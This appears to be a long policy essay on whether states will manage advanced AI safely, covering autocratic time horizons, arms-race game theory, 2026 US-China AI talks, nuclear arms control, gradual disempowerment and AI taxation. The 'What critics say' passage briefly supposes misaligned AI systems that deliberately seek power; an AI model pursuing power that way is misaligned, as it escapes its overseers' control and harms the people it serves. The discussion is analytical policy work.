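In theory, an autocrat who expects a long reign has more reason to plan ahead. Someone with a 5% yearly chance of losing power can expect about twenty years in office and gives an outcome ten years away a weight of 60%. If he also takes a third of national income, as Olson's stationary bandit does, the $15 of avoided damage is worth about $3 to him, so he pays for the flood defence. But if the yearly chance of a coup rises to 25%, the same $15 is worth 28 cents to him, and he gains more by spending the dollar on something else, such as his own security. Even the secure autocrat gives an outcome fifty years away a weight of only 8%.

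China's one-child policy is a good test of the idea that autocracies plan further ahead, and it illustrates why long-term planning does little good if nobody can tell the planners they are wrong. The government introduced the policy in 1980 to hold down the population for decades, and enforced it, often brutally, until the end of 2015. An elected government would have struggled to sustain such a policy. But China's leaders were slow to change course when fertility had fallen and demographers warned them about ageing. The population began to shrink in 2022, by which time the government was urging couples to have three children.

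Democracies are better at hearing such complaints. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, because journalists report hunger and governments fear the voters. Voters who ignore preparation still reward relief, so they at least get relief. During China's Great Leap Forward, by contrast, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state kept taking grain, and tens of millions of people starved.

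Broader comparisons give autocracy little support. Scheffer told Resource that a premodern state's chances of survival differed very little between constitutional forms, though hardly any of those states was a democracy in the modern sense. Growth is a rough guide to whether a country has been investing in its future, and democracies seem to grow faster. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that countries that became democratic had incomes about 20% higher after 25 years than they would otherwise have had. However, growth is a poor measure of how well a state handles rare catastrophes, which is the ability that matters most for advanced AI.

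### Norway's oil fund

Some democracies have planned decades ahead. Norway began producing oil in 1971, and in 1990 its parliament created a fund to save part of the income. The government made the first deposit in 1996. Since 2001 a budget rule has allowed governments to spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return, originally estimated at 4% a year and at 3% since 2017. By late 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

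Circumstances helped Norway save its oil money. It already had a competent civil service and a settled democracy when the oil arrived. The money was new, so saving it did not require cuts to pensions or hospitals. The main parties backed the spending rule, so none of them could win an election by promising to spend everything. Living Norwegians also benefit from the money they are keeping for their grandchildren, because its annual return pays for a substantial share of public services.

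The fund has limited legal protection because its spending rule is a political agreement that a majority in parliament could drop. The rule also lets governments spend more in a downturn, as they did in 2020. Similar flexibility has helped Norway's constitution last since 1814. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100, and that Ginsburg and Melton credit the survival of Norway's to how easily parliament can amend it. This is awkward for reformers who want firm limits on AI, because the flexibility that helps a rule survive also makes it easier for a government to weaken.

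Saving oil money was also easier in one respect than restraining AI would be, because no company had to stop selling a profitable product. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer parallel. Governments agreed to phase down chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, although the worst harm lay decades ahead. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, so a government gained little by staying out. It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute for their most capable models, so a limit on those models would cost them more than the protocol cost DuPont.

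## What do states do when their own survival is at stake?

Many officials fear that giving up advanced AI could leave their country open to attack, which no government that signed the Montreal Protocol feared about giving up a spray-can gas. The first half of the counterargument to relying on the state starts from this fear. A state has to survive among other states before it can protect anyone, so the people who run it may gamble with the population's safety to keep rivals from getting ahead.

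### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to protect them from one another, so each one arms itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm as well, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. John Herz, a German-American political scientist, named this the security dilemma in 1950. Even two governments that want only to be left alone can frighten each other into an arms race.

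Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as they can with a border fortress, and severe when neither is true. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers overall, but its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a browser is as useful for breaking in as for making repairs. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A Chinese official could make the same case about American models.

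Realist political scientists think such behaviour follows from the lack of a world government, whatever kind of regime a country has. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states which neglect their defence suffer for it, and that others learn from their example. He thought a sensible state would seek enough power to be safe and then stop, since too much would drive its neighbours into an alliance against it. John Mearsheimer disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that because no government can know what its rivals will want in twenty years, or how much power it will then need, a great power is safe only if it dominates its own region and keeps any rival from dominating another.

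American policy on China sounds closer to Mearsheimer's view. Elbridge Colby, the top policy official at the Pentagon, said in December 2026 that Washington did not want to strangle China but did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A balance that favours the United States cannot also favour China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the policy researcher Zilan Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer from any of them.

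Qian blames an anxiety based on weak evidence. For example, people point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and China's shortage is of advanced chips. Mearsheimer would presumably reply that the anxiety is reasonable even if the evidence is poor. The disagreement matters because better information can correct a mistake about China's power supply but cannot show what a future Chinese government will do with AI.

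Realism also explains less than its proponents claim. France has had nuclear weapons since 1960 and Germany has none, yet German governments do not treat France as a threat. States can escape the security dilemma, though France and Germany did so only after several wars and decades of building shared institutions.

### States made by war

The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought that European states came into existence through preparing for war. By his count, Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers who could raise more money and men absorbed their rivals, and the institutions they built for war often outlasted it. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to fight France, dropped it after Waterloo, brought it back in 1842 and has had one ever since.

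In a 1985 essay, Tilly compared this process to a protection racket, in which a gangster charges shopkeepers for protection from dangers that he partly creates himself. Olson's stationary bandit at least keeps other bandits away, whereas Tilly's ruler may provoke them. If Tilly is right, today's states descend from the winners of a long contest in raising armies, and that contest did little to reward rulers who cared about people a century ahead. (It did force rulers to bargain with the people who paid and fought for them.)

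His account fits Europe best. The sociologist Miguel Centeno has shown that wars in nineteenth-century Latin America mostly left governments with debts instead of strong tax offices. Conquest has also become rare since 1945, so many weak states survive without much of an army. But the United States and China plan for war with each other, and most frontier developers are based in those two countries.

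In Lewis and Runciman's transcript, Runciman attributes America's wartime waste to the "insane appetite for risk" that states have when their existence is threatened. A sunken ship hurts its crew and taxpayers, but a failed gamble on AI might hurt people everywhere. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a gamble of this kind. Some of its physicists worried early on that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues calculated that this was all but impossible, and the army tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

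### Removing people from weapons decisions

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees it go. Runciman thinks states can do the same by letting machines decide when to fire, because a machine has no qualms. He says China is investing heavily in AI weapons precisely so that, in a confrontation over Taiwan, it can signal that fewer people are involved in its decisions than in America's.

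The logic is sound, but he offers no evidence that this is China's motive. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to launch its missiles if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. It kept the system secret, which suggests that Perimeter wasn't meant as a signal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests a simpler motive in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Speed gives each side a reason to automate even if nobody is bluffing. Liao expects that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless somebody sets clear limits.

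A slower process can be safer. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles.

### A race between two states

In a simple model, two states can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each state does better by racing whether the other is careful (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be careful do not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

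That version leaves out accidents. Suppose racing by one or both states carries a chance *p* of a disaster in which each loses *L*. Every payoff except those for joint care then falls by the expected loss, *pL*. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −*pL*, 4 − *pL* |
| A races | 4 − *pL*, −*pL* | 1 − *pL*, 1 − *pL* |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 − *pL* by racing, so A does better by being careful once *pL* exceeds 1. If B races, A faces the same danger either way and still gains a point by racing. Neither state now has a reason to switch alone, whether both are careful or both are racing. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each state prefers to be careful as long as it can trust the other to be careful too.

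The game also shows how much A must trust B. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. Racing leaves A worse off by *pL* − 1 if B is careful and better off by 1 if B races. Care is therefore the better choice when *q*(*pL* − 1) is greater than 1 − *q*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/*pL*. With a 10% chance of a disaster and a loss of 20, *pL* is 2, and A only has to think B more likely than not to be careful. If the loss is 12.5, A needs to be more than 80% sure. Inspectors and satellites help by raising *q*. When *pL* is below 1, inspection alone cannot help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would be careful.

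Both governments have to believe in the danger. If Washington puts *pL* at 0.5 and Beijing puts it at 3, Washington races, and Beijing's best reply is to race too. The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer brought an independent 10% risk, a second one would raise the total to 19%. With *L* at 20, joining the race would add 1.8 to a state's expected losses and gain it one point, so it would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

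The game's most troubling weakness as a guide to what protects people is that *L* is the loss as officials count it. During the Cold War, the American government built a bunker for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia so that the state could carry on after a nuclear war that killed much of the population. Suppose the people's loss from an AI disaster would be 20, but officials who expect the state to survive count it as 8. At a 10% risk, *pL* is 2 for the people and 0.8 for the government. The government therefore races, even though its people would be better off if both sides held back.

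### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that the race avoids disaster. The winner of a safe race gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses a safe race gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning.

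When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, its rival would do better by cutting safety and overtaking it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%.

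Amodei similarly argues, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible. The formula supports him only if widening the lead does not increase enmity. If chip controls doubled both America's lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader's safety level would not change.

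Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This need not contradict the case for inspection, because the assurance game depends on knowing whether a rival is being careful, not how close it is to winning. Ideally, an inspector would report on a laboratory's safety but not its progress, though it may be hard to check safety without learning how good the laboratory's models are. The paper's model leaves out agreements between the teams, so it cannot show whether a treaty would work.

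### What Washington and Beijing did

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, visited Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and that China wanted to stop American progress.

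On the same visit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In November Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, and that he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Joint work on testing could matter more than the warning channel, because it might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

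Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act on its own in major operations. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not yet defined a major operation. The understanding is slight evidence against Runciman's theory, since a state that wanted to advertise that its machines have no qualms would be unlikely to agree to keep people in charge.

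The race continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The Pentagon had already announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. People who believe that will accept far more danger. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *pL* would have to exceed 7 before a state preferred joint care.

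Contacts between the two militaries grew as well. Officials held crisis talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the two sides were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. So far they have cooperated where neither risks falling behind in the AI race. This may well prevent a war started by a misunderstanding, but it does not slow the development of AI.

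### Nuclear arms control as a test

Defenders of the state can reply that fear for survival also encourages restraint. A government that fears its rivals should also fear an AI system that nobody controls, since such a system may well harm the country that built it. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's ruling party has its own reasons to want that control, since it tolerates no rival at home.

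Nuclear weapons are the best test of this reply, because both superpowers knew a nuclear war could destroy them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to one. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests. They agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, once each had satellites that could count the other's silos. A 1987 treaty let inspectors into missile bases, and the world's stockpile has since fallen from about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000.

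By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. Fear of a shared disaster seems to restrain states much better when each can see what the other is doing, as the assurance game predicts.

Arms control is now weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*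 (2026) reports.

Earlier talks ended because of disputes over other issues. China did not follow up a meeting with American officials in November 2023, citing American arms for Taiwan, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Trump said in November that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make, which fits the security dilemma.

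The nuclear record only partly supports the reply. States did restrain themselves, but the first treaty came eighteen years after Hiroshima and took a near-disaster to bring about. The AI talks could become as fragile as the nuclear ones if either government treats them as a favour it can withdraw in the next dispute over Taiwan.

### Putting AI under international control

A plan to avoid the security dilemma by moving dangerous technology from rival states to an international body can still serve one country's interests. Waqar Zaidi's history of two such attempts, which Simon Chesterman reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*, covers aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950. Campaigners hoped that civil flying would bind countries together through trade while an international air force stopped aggressors. In practice, many of their plans meant putting their own country's aircraft under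 an international flag. *The Economist* suspected the French of this in the 1930s, although it still found the case for international control overwhelming.

By 1944, when the great powers met to plan the United Nations, enthusiasm for a truly international air force had faded. Article 43 of the UN Charter instead called for governments to lend national forces to the Security Council under agreements they would negotiate as soon as possible. They have never concluded such an agreement. In 1947, the permanent members could not even agree on the size of their contributions.

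The plan for atomic energy failed over whether disarmament or international controls would come first. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, and insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each feared being defenceless if the other cheated halfway through. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

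Governments have accepted international bodies with more modest powers. One UN agency sets technical standards for civil aviation, and another, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Its inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop one. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

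Chesterman doubts that a similar agency would suit AI. Nuclear energy needs particular materials, and atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, but he expects AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. UN bodies also deal badly with private companies, which build most advanced AI. He is right about small models and copied weights, but training the most capable models still takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few firms can make. American export controls depend on this bottleneck, and an inspectorate could use it too.

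Politics may be the greater obstacle. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an AI agency. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chesterman adds that no event comparable to Hiroshima has yet shown people what AI can do. He wrote before the Hugging Face breach, but it hardly changes his point because nobody died.

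Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposed a much stricter agreement in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the scale of AI training, kept advanced chips in monitored data centres, and acted against countries that stayed outside and broke the limits. Even this plan leaves enforcement to states, since no international body has an army. Inspectors could assure two frightened governments that neither was cheating, but they would need the backing of a powerful state to stop a government determined to race.

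## Would a state that no longer needed its people serve them?

Rivalry between states has often given ordinary people some bargaining power, because a government that wants an army needs people to pay for it and fight in it. In 1918, after Britain had depended on millions of soldiers and munitions workers for more than three years, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The second half of the argument against relying on the state is that advanced AI could take this bargaining power away.

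*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is named for the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work they depended on. The paper argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and because these institutions cannot run without human workers. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that once AI removes the need for those workers, voting will count for less too. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals.

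### Taxes, soldiers and laws

States depend on their people for money. A government funded by wage taxes gains when people are healthy, educated and in work, and it has to keep them willing to pay. If AI systems earned most of a country's income, the government could tax a handful of companies instead. Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and so depends little on taxing its people.

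A state also needs people who will carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, which thousands of people had come to defend, and the coup collapsed on its third day. A state with autonomous drones and AI surveillance would need far fewer willing officers. A small group might use such forces to seize power. Even without a coup, an elected government could ignore protests more safely if it were sure its police would obey.

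The legal system depends on people in a similar way. In 1985 a British jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked papers about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge had all but told them to convict. If AI systems drafted the statutes and decided the cases, nobody could refuse like this, and the law might grow too complicated for people to follow or challenge. This part of the argument is less convincing than the rest, because AI could also cheaply give ordinary people the kind of legal advice that only the rich can afford today.

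Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain the same danger as a matter of investment. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. Like Olson's stationary bandit, a state pays for schools and roads because it can tax the extra output. It would get much less back if AI could do the work more cheaply. Parents may always want human teachers, as people often object, but Drago and Laine reply that the difficulty will be finding anyone with a reason to pay them. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs some workers and its rulers know that the wells will run dry.

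Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that rich countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, and that AI could break the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else. Elites would then have reason to roll back public education and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. He thinks the economy might shrink, whereas Drago and Laine expect enormous wealth that most people won't share in.

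### A richer state with less use for workers

A state could grow richer while needing its workers less. Suppose, for example, that wages make up 60% of national income and the state taxes them at 40%. Capital income, such as profits and rent, makes up the other 40%, and the state taxes it at 20%. AI then doubles national income but cuts the wage share to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
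| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 24 | 16 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 32 |
| Total revenue | 32 | 48 |
| Wage earners' part of revenue | 75% | 33% |

Revenue rises by half, from 32 to 48, while wage earners' share of it falls from three quarters to one third. Before the change, a general strike would have cost the state at least 24 of its 32. Afterwards, provided the machines kept running without the strikers, it would cost 16 and leave 32, as much as the state used to collect from everyone.

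In this example, revenue falls from 32% of national income to 24%, so the state has grown more slowly than the economy. Raising the tax on capital income to 30% would bring revenue back to 32%. But wage earners would then supply only a quarter of it, so the state would depend on them even less.

A falling wage share does not by itself remove the state's reason to invest in people. At the original rates, the state still collects 40 cents from an extra dollar of wages and only 20 cents from an extra dollar of profit, so a training course that raised wages by a dollar would bring in twice as much tax as a subsidy that raised profits by a dollar. Drago and Laine are right only if AI becomes so good that education no longer raises what most people can earn.

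### How far European budgets might shift

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model automation and public budgets in the European Union with 2023 data. EU countries together tax labour income at 37% and capital income at 19.6%, and employees receive about 52% of the value the economy produces. The model assumes that machines initially save 20% of the cost of each task they take over. In its main scenario, they take over another 5% of all private-sector tasks and 2.5% of tasks in public services such as schools and hospitals. Bastani and his co-authors offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

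If public services grow in line with what people want, output rises by 12% and the deficit still widens by 0.87% of output. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from income moving from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. If the government holds services at their present level, output rises by 14% and the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. A government could therefore improve its budget balance by about 2.4% of output by refusing voters the better services they would like. The model does not predict whether it would refuse. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

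The deficit rises more than three times as much in Slovakia as in Luxembourg, mainly because Slovakia taxes labour so much more heavily than capital. Ownership of the new capital makes a bigger difference. If foreigners own all of it and Europe taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit widens by 2.9% of output, even with services fixed. Taxing the capital where companies use it would limit the increase to 0.2% with services fixed, or 0.8% otherwise. This matters for Europe because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

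The model gives only modest support to the idea that states will stop needing workers. Wages rise by 2.8% in the main scenario, and by the model's figures, workers' share of taxes on income falls only from about 67% to 63%. Even if machines took over another tenth of all tasks in both sectors, that share would still be about 58%. But Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a task finds other work, which leaves out the mass unemployment that Drago and Laine fear. They also assume that firms can rent as much capital as they want. When they fix the amount of capital instead, wages fall by 9 to 10%.

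Mass unemployment has not arrived so far. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 that they found no widespread displacement in the United States. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

### Taxing AI while governments still want to

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. A token tax would be a surcharge on that bill. Developers would owe it to the country where the customer used the model, wherever the data centre was, so countries without frontier developers would also receive revenue. Cloud companies would check the token counts that developers reported.

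The timing makes sense, because a government that still depends on wage earners has good reason to plan for losing their taxes. The design is weaker. Irwin and his co-authors would tax only final consumption and exempt AI services that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on the AI, so the tax would do little to keep accountants in work.

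A bigger problem is that a state funded by token taxes would itself be a kind of rentier state. The tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would not make the government need pensioners or pupils any more. People would still depend on the government choosing to spend the money on them.

A public stake in the companies might give people a firmer claim. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure that technology firms would pay into. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes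 out of 100. But Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move the taxed activity elsewhere, and that the industry may capture the politicians who write the tax.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Oil states provide the best evidence of how governments behave when their money does not come from taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and fund security forces. It can also make a country rich without spreading the education and skilled work that help people organise.

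Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that relying on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic in a 2011 study. They pointed out that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been an autocracy anyway, so they followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. On the whole, countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on these resources, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

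Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did little visible harm to democracy before about 1980, but that oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democratic after that. Many governments had nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and begun to keep profits that used to go to foreign companies. Ross seems to have the stronger argument, because the theory is about money that reaches the state, and for much of the period Haber and Menaldo studied, a large part of the oil money did not reach it.

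Even if Ross is right, oil has mostly helped autocracies survive, and established democracies have seldom fallen because of it. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, already a settled democracy when it found oil, is the usual example. But Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the government still needs working people to supply much of the rest, as well as to staff its army and courts. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can handle a windfall, but not what would happen to a democracy that hardly needed its people at all.

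Some autocracies have also shared their oil money. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

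The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. But as Drago and Laine point out, better surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless, and a ruler would then lose this reason to be generous.

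### What critics say

Some critics doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper but argues that even its quieter paths require misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, and that these paths are much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. Defenders of the thesis reply that this depends on what "aligned" means. A perfectly obedient AI system can still replace a ministry's staff, leaving the ministry less dependent on people. Only an AI system that acted on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, rather than simply obeying a paying customer, would rule this out.

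Others expect a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. They may well be right, but it would make little difference to most citizens. Carvalho similarly asks who would control the people who control the AI.

A more hopeful objection is that people can live well without wages. Retired people already do so on savings and pensions, and in future everyone could own shares in the AI economy or live on taxes from it. Defenders reply that it is hard to buy a share of that economy, because its most valuable companies may be new ones. Until Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, for example, an ordinary index fund could own part of the company only indirectly, through investors such as Amazon and Google. Defenders also think that Americans and Britons overestimate how secure property rights are. A plan that relies on owning shares also does little for people who have none,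 unless the state gives them some.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The training pauses of 2026 are a small reason to doubt this assumption. Voters who see their jobs disappearing could demand longer pauses while the state still needs their taxes. But a slow decline may never produce an event alarming enough to unite them.

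### Whether elections would still work

Voters can hold power over a government even when the economy does not need their work. EU governments pay out cash benefits worth 17.6% of GDP, much of it to retired people. Pensioners are numerous and they vote, so few governments dare to cut their pensions openly. But a government can quietly let benefits fall behind economic growth. In Bastani's main scenario, benefits that rise only with prices or wages grow by at most 2.8% while the economy grows by about 12%.

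Pensioners also have allies that people in a fully automated state would lack. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them, and judges and officials will enforce the law that grants them. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has argued that elections keep the peace partly because the vote count shows roughly how many people would be on each side in a fight. A government that loses by a wide margin therefore has reason to leave quietly. If machines did the fighting, a government could learn much less from the vote about the danger of staying.

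Governments leave office partly because they fear a fight if they stay, but also because of habit, law and reputation, which are strong in old democracies. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. This is encouraging, since AI may make many democracies richer. But all of those countries needed human workers and soldiers, so their record may not apply to a state that does not need them.

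Elections could probably survive the loss of wage taxes for a good while, as long as soldiers, police officers and judges were still people who expected the results to count. Elections would be much less secure if AI had replaced those people too. A democracy worried about this has more reason to keep people in its army, police and courts than to try to preserve wages' share of national income regardless of the consequences.

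## Can a constitution limit what a government does with AI?

A democracy that keeps people in its army, police and courts relies on the design of its institutions instead of the goodwill of its leaders. Advocates of constitutional reform want to go further. If a state becomes dangerous because of how it raises money, who carries out its orders and how its leaders lose office, people can change those arrangements. Runciman expects this to be politically hard, but easier than changing how people behave.

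Britain did something similar with interest rates. Ministers used to set them, and had a reason to cut them before an election even if inflation followed. In 1997 a new government gave the decision to the Bank of England, so ministers' patience mattered much less. But that government benefited from giving up the power because lenders trusted it more. A government that limits its own use of AI in policing or war gets no such quick reward.

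### Strong enough to control AI

A state that can control AI companies may also be able to control everyone else. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe this problem using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that citizens cannot restrain it. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and its organised citizens keep pace with each other, and AGI could push it out on either side.

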